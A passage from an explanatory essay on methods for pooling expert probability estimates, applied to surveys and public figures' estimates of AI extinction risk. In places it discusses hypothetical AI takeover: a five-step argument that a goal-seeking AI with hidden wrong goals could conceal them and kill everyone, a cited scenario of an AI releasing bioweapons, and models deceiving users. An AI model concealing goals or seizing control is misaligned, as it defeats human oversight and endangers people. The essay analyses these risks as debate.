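| Geometric mean of odds | Average the ten log-odds, then convert back | 2% |
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 1% + 90%) / 10 | 9.9% |

The rules differ mainly in how much they let the tenth expert count.

### Averaging the probabilities

Statisticians call the arithmetic mean the linear pool. For n people, it is:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

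Nine answers of 0.01 add up to 0.09. A tenth answer of 0.90 brings the total to 0.99, and dividing by ten gives an average of 0.099, or 9.9%. A weighted average multiplies each answer by a weight and adds the results, with the weights adding up to 1.

This rule suits someone who thinks one expert has the right model but doesn't know which. If each of the ten is equally likely to be that expert, there is a 90% chance that the correct figure is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 90%, so the overall probability is 9.9%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for the first and 80% for the second, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers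 a layperson who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell whom to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5%.

The dispute about superintelligence looks a lot like this, because optimists and pessimists use different models of what advanced AI would be. But if the nine experts all rely on the same model, the panel contains only two models, and someone who found them equally plausible would average their estimates and get 45.5%.

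The linear pool also barely changes with how confident the majority is. If the nine had said one in a million instead of 1%, the mean would fall only from 9.9% to 9.0%. The pool also gives too little weight to agreement between people with separate evidence. Suppose two experts start from 50%, examine unrelated evidence, and each arrive at 80%. Tammet and colleagues calculate that someone with both sets of evidence should be 94% confident, but the average of the two answers is still 80%.

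### Averaging the log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p / (1 − p). A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1/99, and 90% corresponds to odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds. On this scale, the step from 1% down to 0.1% is as large as the step from 50% up to 91%.

For the ten experts, the calculation is:

1. The log-odds of 1% are ln(1/99) = −4.595, and those of 90% are ln(9) = 2.197.
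2. The total is 9 × (−4.595) + 2.197, or about −39.16.
3. Dividing by ten gives −3.916.
4. The pooled odds are e to the power −3.916, which is 0.0199, or about 1 to 50.
5. The pooled probability is 0.0199 / 1.0199, or 1.95%.

Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives the same answer, so people also call this rule the geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pooling.

Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds and therefore add to the log-odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes averaging log-odds as averaging the experts' evidence. Another advantage, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is that this method gives substantial weight to experts' very low probabilities. Suppose nine people who know little about a machine say it has a 10% chance of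 exploding, and an engineer who has looked inside says one in a million. The linear pool gives 9%, and the log-odds average gives 3.4%.

If the experts' evidence were completely separate, even this would be too cautious. We should then add up what each expert had learned, which requires knowing the probability they started from. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two experts, and the same reasoning works for ten. If all ten started at 50%, the nine who ended at 1% each found strong evidence of safety, and the combined probability of catastrophe is about one in 100 quadrillion. If all ten started at 1%, those nine found no evidence either way, while the tenth found evidence that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 891. The combined probability is then 90%. The same ten answers can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on the starting probability, which nobody recorded.

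Averaging log-odds is a compromise for experts whose evidence partly overlaps. Its main weakness is that one answer near 0% or 100% can dominate. If one of the nine changes their answer from 1% to one in a million, the result falls from 2% to 0.8%. If that person writes 0%, the result is zero, whatever the other nine think. Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but their choice of number affects the result. Replacing a single zero with 0.1% gives 1.6%, and replacing it with 0.0001% gives 0.8%.

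### The median and trimmed means

With an even number of people, the median is the average of the two middle answers. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of answers from the top and bottom and averages the rest. Both limit the effect of careless mistakes. If the tenth expert meant to type 0.90% but left out the decimal point and entered 90%, the mistake multiplied the arithmetic mean by ten but didn't change the median.

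The median would also stay where it was if the tenth expert had seen an alarming test result that the others hadn't. It ignores dissenters until they are about half the panel, and then it changes abruptly:

| Experts who say 90% (the rest say 1%) | Median | Log-odds average | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 1% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| 4 of 10 | 1% | 13% | 36.6% |
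| 5 of 10 | 45.5% | 23% | 45.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 90% | 37% | 54.4% |

The trimmed mean shifts with fewer dissenters. With one answer dropped from each end, a second dissenter raises it from 1% to 12%. No formula can show whether a dissenter is careless or well informed, so anyone who uses these rules should first ask the people with unusual answers to explain their reasoning.

### Pushing the result away from 50%

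Forecasting researchers often adjust a pooled probability by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. The usual formula is:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log-odds by a. A value above 1 makes the forecast more extreme, and a value below 1 makes it more moderate.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. First, errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but may be many points too low, so the mean ends up too close to 50%. This doesn't affect the median. Second, forecasters know they lack some of the available information, so they sensibly give estimates closer to 50%, which affects every method of combining forecasts. If everyone says 60%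 for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

Extremizing makes the ten experts' combined estimate, which is already small, much smaller. With a = 2.5, the value Baron and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, the arithmetic mean falls from 9.9% to 0.4%, and the log-odds average falls from 2% to about 1 in 18,000. The latter is much lower than any individual panelist's estimate.

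The adjustment is hard to justify here because it corrects for evidence that forecasters have not shared with one another, and AI researchers have mostly read the same papers. The result also depends on which probability the forecast is pushed away from. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that this should be a prior probability, which need not be 50%. Suppose the experts started from a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, because technologies rarely cause one. Their pooled forecast of 2% is above that prior, so a mild factor of 1.5 would raise it to 8%. The same factor applied away from 50% would lower it to 0.3%.

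*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, within its model, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to improve a forecast than to harm it. This is a good reason to use one across hundreds of ordinary questions, but a weaker reason when there is only one question and an error in the reassuring direction could do far more harm than an error in the other. Some panels need the opposite correction, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) covers when to "anti-extremize". Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

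### Which rules have scored best

Researchers compare these rules on questions with known answers, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Counting how often a forecast is on the right side of 50% would be much less informative. Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear and log-odds averages of any two estimates always fall on the same side of 50%, so this count can't distinguish the two rules when they combine only two estimates.

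Baron and colleagues scored forecasts of 80 questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Among forecasters who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the median scored 0.176 and the mean 0.187, where lower is better. After extremizing, the mean did better than the median, scoring 0.148 against 0.160. The researchers chose the best amount of extremizing for each rule after they knew the answers, which makes the adjusted scores look better than they should. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) found that a rule based on log-odds beat several common alternatives on 69 geopolitical events, with forecasts from more than 1,300 people.

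Tests with AI forecasters don't favour averaging log-odds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts on each of 1,610 questions and scored almost the same with the mean (0.1140), the trimmed mean (0.1142) and the median (0.1138), where lower is better. A single forecast scored 0.1182. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the arithmetic mean scored 0.313 on a cleaned set of 94 questions, better than the median (0.343) and the log-odds average. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models had little skill on these questions. The mean probably came first because it stays closest to 50%, which reduces the penalty when forecasts are confident and often wrong.

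The more consistent result is that combining forecasts improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's on the 38 questions that had resolved from the 2022 existential risk tournament.

None of this settles which rule to use for superintelligence, because most resolved questions drew forecasts in a range where the rules nearly agree. If nine experts say 30% and one says 60%, the linear pool gives 33.0% and the log-odds average gives 32.7%. The rules disagree when some forecasts are close to zero and others aren't, but the Brier score barely separates them there. If the catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 9.9% scores 0.0098. To tell which was better calibrated, we would need roughly a hundred similar situations, in which one rule would predict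 two catastrophes and the other ten. The best amount of extremizing is also estimated from past questions, which we don't have for extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as misaligned with the goal of producing useful forecasts in this field, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

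### Weighting experts by test results

All the rules so far treat the experts equally unless someone chooses weights. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", the weights come from a test. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field, whose answers are known or soon will be. They give ranges, for example from a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below to one they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

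Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the Classical Model as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis. If an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, about nine out of ten should contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would miss five or more out of ten only about once in 600 tests, so we should reject the hypothesis that an expert who misses that many is well calibrated. An expert could pass this test by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score that rewards narrow ones. Hanea and Nane explain how the two scores combine into a weight for each expert in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, called a linear pool.

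According to *Expert Elicitation*, fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. The advantage shrinks when the weights are set on some of the calibration questions and tested on the rest.

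In the ten-expert example, the combined estimate depends heavily on the performance weights. It would be 1% if the dissenter did badly on the test and got no weight, but 45.5% if they earned half of the total weight.

Using the model here would require calibration questions that test the same kind of knowledge as the question about catastrophe. Good candidates exist for parts of the problem, such as how quickly benchmark scores will rise, how often testers will catch new models deceiving their users, or how many months a government will take to respond to an incident. Weighted answers to these could be valuable. The model is unlikely to help much with the final question, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk and so gives little basis for weighting optimists or pessimists more heavily.

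### Representing every defensible view

Engineers who design nuclear plants face a similar problem when they estimate how likely an earthquake is to shake the ground harder than a plant can withstand, including earthquakes too rare to appear in local records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) explains that experts disagree because the data and models are so uncertain that several interpretations are often possible. It introduced a procedure named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which wrote the report. The current guidance is *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018).

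The stated aim in 1997, according to an NRC glossary, was to capture the full distribution of opinion in the "informed technical community", from its central view to its extremes. Members of this imagined community count as informed if they know the data for the particular site. A later NRC report describes the target as the range of "technically defensible interpretations", which emphasizes the arguments rather than the people who hold them.

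In the more elaborate studies, a team gathers the data, holds workshops where supporters of competing models present and defend them, and then builds a logic tree. Each branch is one answer to a disputed question, such as how large an earthquake a fault can produce. The team weights each branch and records its reasons, and independent reviewers follow the work throughout. The result is a distribution of hazard estimates that readers can trace to specific disagreements.

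The team assigns a weight to each interpretation, regardless of how many experts favour it. If the team gave the lone dissenter's model a weight of 20% and the majority's model 80%, the mean would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 1%, or 18.8%. The team could also leave out the dissenter's model if it found that model indefensible.

A version for superintelligence would need branches for the main points of disagreement, including how soon AI will far exceed human abilities and how likely such systems are to develop dangerous goals. It would also need a shared body of evidence, including the AI companies' unpublished test results, and evaluators trusted by both sides to judge even the models that the evaluators themselves don't believe. The hardest part would be agreeing on what makes an interpretation defensible. Seismologists can check a model against recorded earthquakes, even if the largest ones are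 missing from the record. Some AI researchers think any model that ends in human extinction is speculation, while others would say the same of any model that assumes control will be easy. Even without agreement on this, readers could see from a published tree which branches account for most of the risk.

### Answers that are surprisingly popular

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that can choose a minority's answer over the majority's. People give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

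Suppose researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people wrongly say yes. Those people expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The 35% who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they know the mistake is easy to make. If people predict on average that 25% will say no, then "no" is surprisingly popular at 35%, and the method picks it. Across several hundred test questions, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

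Suppose the ten experts are asked whether a catastrophe is more likely than not, and one says yes. If the other nine expect 3% of the panel to say yes and the dissenter expects 13%, the average prediction is 4%. The actual share is 10%, which is higher than predicted, so the method's answer is yes. If the ten had predicted 20% on average, the answer would be no.

The AI Impacts survey could easily include a second question about how respondents expect their colleagues to answer. In 2023, 47% of respondents put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more. Nobody asked them how many of their colleagues would do the same, so we can't tell whether 47% was more than they expected.

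Treating the result as the answer would be risky, though. The method works when some people know the answer and also know that others have missed it, and nobody knows how superintelligence will turn out. It also depends on people predicting one another's views reasonably well. Safety researchers who spend their days with other safety researchers may overestimate how many people agree with them, which would make their view look less surprisingly popular than it is. Heavy press coverage of AI doom could lead everyone to make the same overestimate. At most, a surprisingly popular minority view would be a reason to examine more closely what the minority thinks it knows.

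### One survey question, two averages

The choice of rule makes a large difference to real answers from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. For the plain question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

These two figures show that most of the mean comes from the more worried half of the respondents. Everyone in the less worried half answered 5% or less, so that half contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The more worried half contributed at least 13.7 points, and their average answer was between 27% and 32%.

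We can't calculate the log-odds average without the individual answers, but an invented panel can illustrate how it behaves. Suppose ten people answer 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 78%. The median is 5%, the mean 16.2%, and the log-odds average 5.4%. If the lowest answer changes to one in a million, the median and mean hardly change, but the log-odds average falls to 2.8%. A real survey would almost certainly also contain zeros. On the separate question about five possible outcomes, Grace and colleagues report that only 64% of respondents gave non-zero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

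The 5% figure fairly represents what a typical researcher thinks. An outsider who considers each respondent equally likely to have the right model should believe something closer to 16.2%. Whether the highest answers deserve that much influence depends on the reasons behind them.

Grace and colleagues use the linear approach for arrival dates. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so a minority who expect high-level machine intelligence very soon can raise the early part of the combined forecast. That forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 5% risk figure is a median, so comparing it with the arrival forecast means comparing results from two different rules.

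### When to publish the whole distribution

Reporting a single number does little harm when the reasonable rules for combining estimates give similar results, as they do for nine answers of 30% and one of 60%. When a calculation requires a single number, as an estimate of expected deaths does, analysts should choose the rule before they see the answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the number they want. They should also explain why the rule suits the panel and report what the other rules would have given.

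When the rules for combining estimates give results that differ by a factor of three or ten, the full distribution is more informative than any summary of it. The median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the distribution changed from each survey to the next. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), which plots every respondent's answer as a separate column, shows that the share who gave such outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. From 2022 to 2023, the share who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

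A distribution can be brief. For a large survey, it would be enough to give the shares of people who answered below 1%, from 1% to 10%, from 10% to 50%, and above 50%. For the panel of ten, the official could write that nine experts said 1% and one said 90%. Readers would then want to know what the tenth expert had seen, which they would have no reason to ask if they read only "2%".

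## Weighing a minority with extreme estimates

Several of the people with the most extreme estimates of AI risk have published their reasons, so readers can examine what they think the majority has missed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said in 2024 that AI had at least a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within a hundred years. Yann LeCun puts the chance near zero. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives no number, but in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous". The blogger he was addressing has published estimates between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

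| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | At least 99% | Human extinction within a hundred years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Near certainty, with no percentage | Everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods; no date |
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | Human extinction by AI; no date |
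| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone within a decade (September 2026) |
| Yann LeCun | Near zero | AI takeover; no date |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they are about different things. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if someone builds superhuman AI. Hinton's 10%, which Prospect dates to a BBC interview on 9 September, covers only the next decade and includes the chance that nobody builds it by then. Someone who agreed completely with Yudkowsky and Soares, but gave superintelligence a 10% chance of being built within ten years, would also put the risk for the decade at about 10%.

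Hinton does not claim his number is reliable. International Business Times quotes him telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun similarly calls these estimates gut feelings.

### What near certainty would take

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In International Business Times' summary, they claim that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. They add that engineers can't inspect a system's plans, because they grow neural networks rather than designing them. A full argument from there to everyone's death needs roughly five steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

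1. Once AI passes the human level, it will go far beyond it.
2. AI that capable will pursue goals, rather than only answering questions.
3. Present training methods will give it goals that leave no room for people.
4. Nobody will notice and correct this in time.
5. The AI will be able to kill everyone, and its goals will give it a reason to.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the usual arguments for the second and third steps. Companies have an economic reason to build AI that pursues goals, and training may produce such systems even if nobody intends it. Useful goals that wouldn't be disastrous also seem hard to find, since nobody has a good way to make a machine pursue what humans want.

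Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five steps, given the earlier ones, should be only 59% sure of the conclusion, because 0.9^5 is about 0.59. With 95% for each step, the result is 77%, and with 99% it is 95%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, a person has to be about 99.8% sure of every step. Moderate doubt about each step therefore rules out near certainty, but it can still leave disaster more likely than not.

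Near certainty can be reasonable when many different paths lead to the same result. Almost anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict the moves. Yudkowsky and Soares see a conflict with superintelligence in much the same way. The comparison supports the fifth step well but gives little support to the third, because chess players are opponents by definition, while people disagree about whether AI would be humanity's opponent.

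Pinker's argument for a very low risk has a different structure. It describes several barriers, and a disaster would have to get past all of them:

- **Limits on intelligence.** Alexander quotes Pinker's view that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
- **No urge to dominate.** The Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports his objection that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. His example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips.
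- **Dependence on people.** AI runs on chips and electricity that humans supply, a point from Pinker's November essay that Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, includes in a satirical summary.
- **Safety engineering.** Pinker wants independent oversight, liability and human control.

The four barriers are not independent. An AI much more capable than Pinker expects would learn more from each experiment and be harder to supervise, and people would have more reason to let it run their factories. If the barriers were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. If each had a 90% chance of holding, it would be one in 10,000. But anyone who sees a 5% chance that Pinker is wrong about intelligence, and thinks the other barriers would then fail too, can't put the risk below 5%.

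Alexander begins his reply, from late September 2026, by disputing the first barrier. He cites occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent, and research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He also points out that size, like intelligence, is a vague idea, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. These are strong arguments against the claim that AI can't become more intelligent than people, and Pinker admits that he underestimated language models. But they don't address Pinker's second barrier, since a more intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone.

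### Splitting steps and adding routes

Pinker has complained for years about long chains of reasoning. In a 2023 passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he accuses people who fear AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". If we test this complaint by multiplying probabilities, the result depends on how we divide the argument. If a sceptic splits each of the five steps above into two and grants each half 90%, the total falls from 59% to 35%. With four parts per step, each still at 90%, it falls to 12%, although nothing about AI has changed. The two halves of a 90% step should get about 95% each, but many people are uncomfortable claiming that much confidence ten times in a row.

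Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

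The low first estimate may have been reasonable. The estimates for the later stages were more clearly wrong, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. It is easy to make the same mistake with the AI argument. If a system has the wrong goals and nobody looking for them has found them, it is probably good at concealment or its supervisors are careless. Either would make the fifth step more likely than it seems today.

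Trump also skipped a stage, because he won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention. An AI disaster could skip stages too. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish the danger of AI with the wrong goals from deliberate misuse and from the gradual effects of building AI into society. A group that used an obedient AI to design a plague would skip the second and third steps. The probability of the five-step chain is therefore a lower limit on the total risk from AI.

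Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, even if people often put bad numbers into the calculation. Yudkowsky, who says he has never estimated this way, goes too far in calling it "a doomed methodology." Writing out the steps also shows where two people disagree. Alexander and Pinker differ mostly about the first two steps, but they could argue about "doom" indefinitely without discovering this.

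Adding up routes to disaster can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Hinton has mentioned biological viruses, computer viruses, cyberattacks and "countless other ways" for AI to get rid of people. If ten routes each have a 5% chance and only one can happen, the total is 50%. If the routes are independent and more than one can happen, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, both totals drop to about 10%. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes that small overestimates can add up in this way even if each one seems reasonable.

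Every route on Hinton's list also requires an AI that would kill people and that nobody stops. If the chance of that is 10%, the combined probability of all the routes can't exceed 10%, however many there are.

Pinker begins his November essay by quoting a scenario from the forecast *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. A story with so many details almost certainly gets some of them wrong. That is a reason not to believe the story, but it is weak evidence about the chance of other kinds of AI disaster.

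### Warnings that failed and warnings that didn't

Another possible test is how past predictions of doom turned out. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists several that did not come true, including nuclear war, exhausted resources and mass starvation from overpopulation. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. That decade had terrible famines, but nothing on this scale, because new varieties of wheat and rice and more fertiliser raised harvests faster than the population grew.

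Other warnings were right. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years, until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were right too.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, worried that an explosion might start a fusion reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. *On AI Doom* recounts how they worked out that this would not happen and mostly stopped worrying. Their calculation, made before any bomb was exploded, showed that air hot enough to burn nitrogen would radiate away more energy than the burning released.

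Even that kind of calculation can be wrong. In 1954, the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. AI researchers are in a much weaker position than those physicists, since they have no equations that predict which goals a future system will learn.

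The minority warnings that people remember are a poor sample for estimating how often such warnings come true. If experts made 1,000 minority warnings over a century and 20 were right, the true rate would be 2%. But if historians remembered 15 of those 20 and only 30 of the 980 false alarms, a third of the remembered warnings would be correct. A writer who collected only failed warnings could make the rate look like zero.

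Warnings of human extinction are also hard to judge by their track record, because nobody would survive to remember one that came true. People who look back will find that every such warning failed to come true, whether these warnings are usually baseless or humanity has been lucky. Successful prevention makes a warning look wrong too. If governments had banned the harmful gases in 1974, the ozone hole might never have formed, and people might now cite Molina and Rowland's warning as a false alarm.

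People have predicted technological catastrophe so often that we should expect such predictions whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The mere fact that somebody is predicting doom is therefore very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. But we can't use this history to judge the reasons behind a particular prediction. The Palladium article treats fear of AI as the latest case of a recurring pattern, but it also accepts that each prediction deserves a separate evaluation.

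### Do these numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor would drop AI extinction probabilities from policy debates. When they reissued *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in October 2026, they wrote that current estimates are no more rigorous than those from two years earlier. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that these numbers rest on neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and large accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from these whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They also reject estimates of how much computing power human-level AI needs that are based on comparisons with the brain, because these rely on doubtful assumptions and don't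 address loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a good forecasting record alone doesn't justify an estimate of extinction risk. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Another does the same, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still overestimate extinction risk by a factor of ten thousand.

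A larger exaggeration would be easier to detect. By their formula, detecting a forecaster who never went below 10% would take roughly ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which is still far more than most people ever make.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. They say a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages high estimates. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the top of their range. The essay leaves out possible reasons for underestimates because it places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. Looking for errors in only one direction biases the answer, so this is a poor rule for forming a belief, though it may be a good one for making laws.

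The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes from the wide spread of estimates that "we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth. The spread does show that many of these people must be wrong, but it gives no reason to think the true figure is near the bottom.

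The main reply to this is that governments have to act on some guess. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, doing nothing is one of the options, so whoever decides has to work with rough probabilities. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 trillion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost at least $1,000 trillion. On those figures, the restriction is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if no official writes down a number. Rejecting it because it probably wouldn't work also relies on a guess about probabilities.

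Narayanan and Kapoor make such a guess themselves. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader objected, rightly it seems, that Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

The rest of their case is stronger. A government that restricts people owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's estimate of 10% isn't such a reason. People also interpret the same number in very different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would associate that label with a figure about a thousand times lower.

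### Why 10% is not Pascal's mugging

Some people dismiss warnings about AI as a case of "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow using magic powers. You don't believe him, but he can always name a reward so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting it seems worth more than your wallet. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed, because it would let anyone who promises a large enough reward control what you do.

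A 10% chance of extinction is serious even if we count only people alive today. With about eight billion people alive, it means about 800 million expected deaths, and even a chance of one in 10,000 means about 800,000. A one-in-a-trillion chance means less than a hundredth of one expected death, so it matters as much as ordinary problems only if we also count an astronomical number of possible future people.

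*Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the same distinction and notes that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that if there is even a 1% chance that the next decade will bring a technology humanity might not survive, that is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions.

A mugger could claim a 10% chance, so we can tell a serious warning from a mugging by asking whether the probability would still look reasonable if the stakes were ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI with Pascal's wager, but they agree that a well-founded 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic consequences for policy. They object that the figure has no sound basis, not that it is too small to matter.

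Even tiny probabilities can matter when someone decides what to do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The arithmetic is right, but even if the risk is large, the chance that any particular research project reduces it by that much could be minute.

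### Four ways to treat the extremes

One option is to discard outliers. This protects readers from cranks, but in 1974 it would also have removed Molina and Rowland. Deciding who counts as an outlier is also difficult. In percentage points, 99% is much further from the median AI researcher's 10% than 0.01% is, so a rule based on that distance would remove only pessimists. In log-odds, the two are almost equally far from 10%. There is also no clear gap between the extremes and the other estimates. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, describes a chart of expert estimates from 2022 that range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly along a logarithmic scale.

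Giving each expert equal weight avoids this choice. In a survey of 1,000 researchers, five people who answered 99% would add about half a percentage point to the mean. But equal weighting is useless for a list of famous names, because reporters choose people whose views are striking. If Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares each count as 99%, Hinton as 10% and LeCun as zero, the average is 61%. Counting Yudkowsky and Soares once, since they wrote their book together, lowers it to 52%.

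A more principled approach limits everyone's confidence to allow for mistakes in their reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk assessment gives only the probability of disaster if its main argument is correct. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

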